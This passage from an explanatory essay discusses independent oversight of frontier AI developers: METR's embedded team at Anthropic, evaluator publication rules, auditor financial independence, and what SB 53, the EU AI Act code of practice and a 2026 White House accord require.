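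The team may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The arrangement seems to go well beyond AAL-1, but auditors at AAL-3 could examine anything, including the architecture.

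METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic lets a middle tier of evaluators publish without permission, but Infobae reports that those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval. Requiring approval can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. If three of ten reviews find serious faults and the company blocks two of those three, the public sees eight reviews, only one of which reports serious faults.

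Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that a bank can't send its regulator away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Another is scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is a strong reason not to be reassured if the team reports no faults, but a weaker reason to discount the faults it does report, since one serious fault can matter however much the team left unread.

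An auditor paid by the companies it audits can lose a client that dislikes its findings. If it has four clients that each pay $1 million, losing one removes a quarter of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after failures by their financial auditors, to warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. For AAL-2, they would require auditors to have varied sources of income and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. For AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Clubic reports that Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Evaluators still depend on the company for access.

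The existing and proposed reviews cover different parts of a decision:

| Review | Evidence and process | Probabilities | Values and final weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework scores from Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments only | Whether the company states a tolerable level | Not examined, apart from the stated tolerance |
| METR's review of the February report | The evidence and reasoning for one rating | A rating in words | Not examined |
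| Audits that Brundage and colleagues propose | Both, in more depth at higher levels | No numerical estimate required | Compared with the company's policies, the law and industry practice |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Both, with a few exclusions | The team may publish its own assessment | Open to the team if Anthropic has recorded them |

### What laws and pledges require

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of AI. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law is binding, but developers write much of the standard themselves. The fines may therefore encourage vague commitments, because it is much harder to violate a framework that says the developer "may consider"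 pausing if a risk reaches 1% than one that promises a pause.

In Europe, the AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must still fulfil their legal duties. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the American laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover only in part. Because developers don't set the code's criteria themselves, they have less room to pass by promising little.

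The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists its signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to new internal controls, independent audits and broader oversight by their boards, according to *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times. These measures concern evidence and process. A board could use them to learn that a release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but it would still have to decide whether that risk was too high.

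The editorial describes extinction scenarios as far from an expert consensus and attributes recent incidents mostly to fixable engineering and oversight failures. It still calls for Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders. Liability would affect a developer's values more directly than an audit does, because a company that must pay for other people's losses has to count them. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so if it considers only its own money, it will count at most 1% of $100 trillion in damage.
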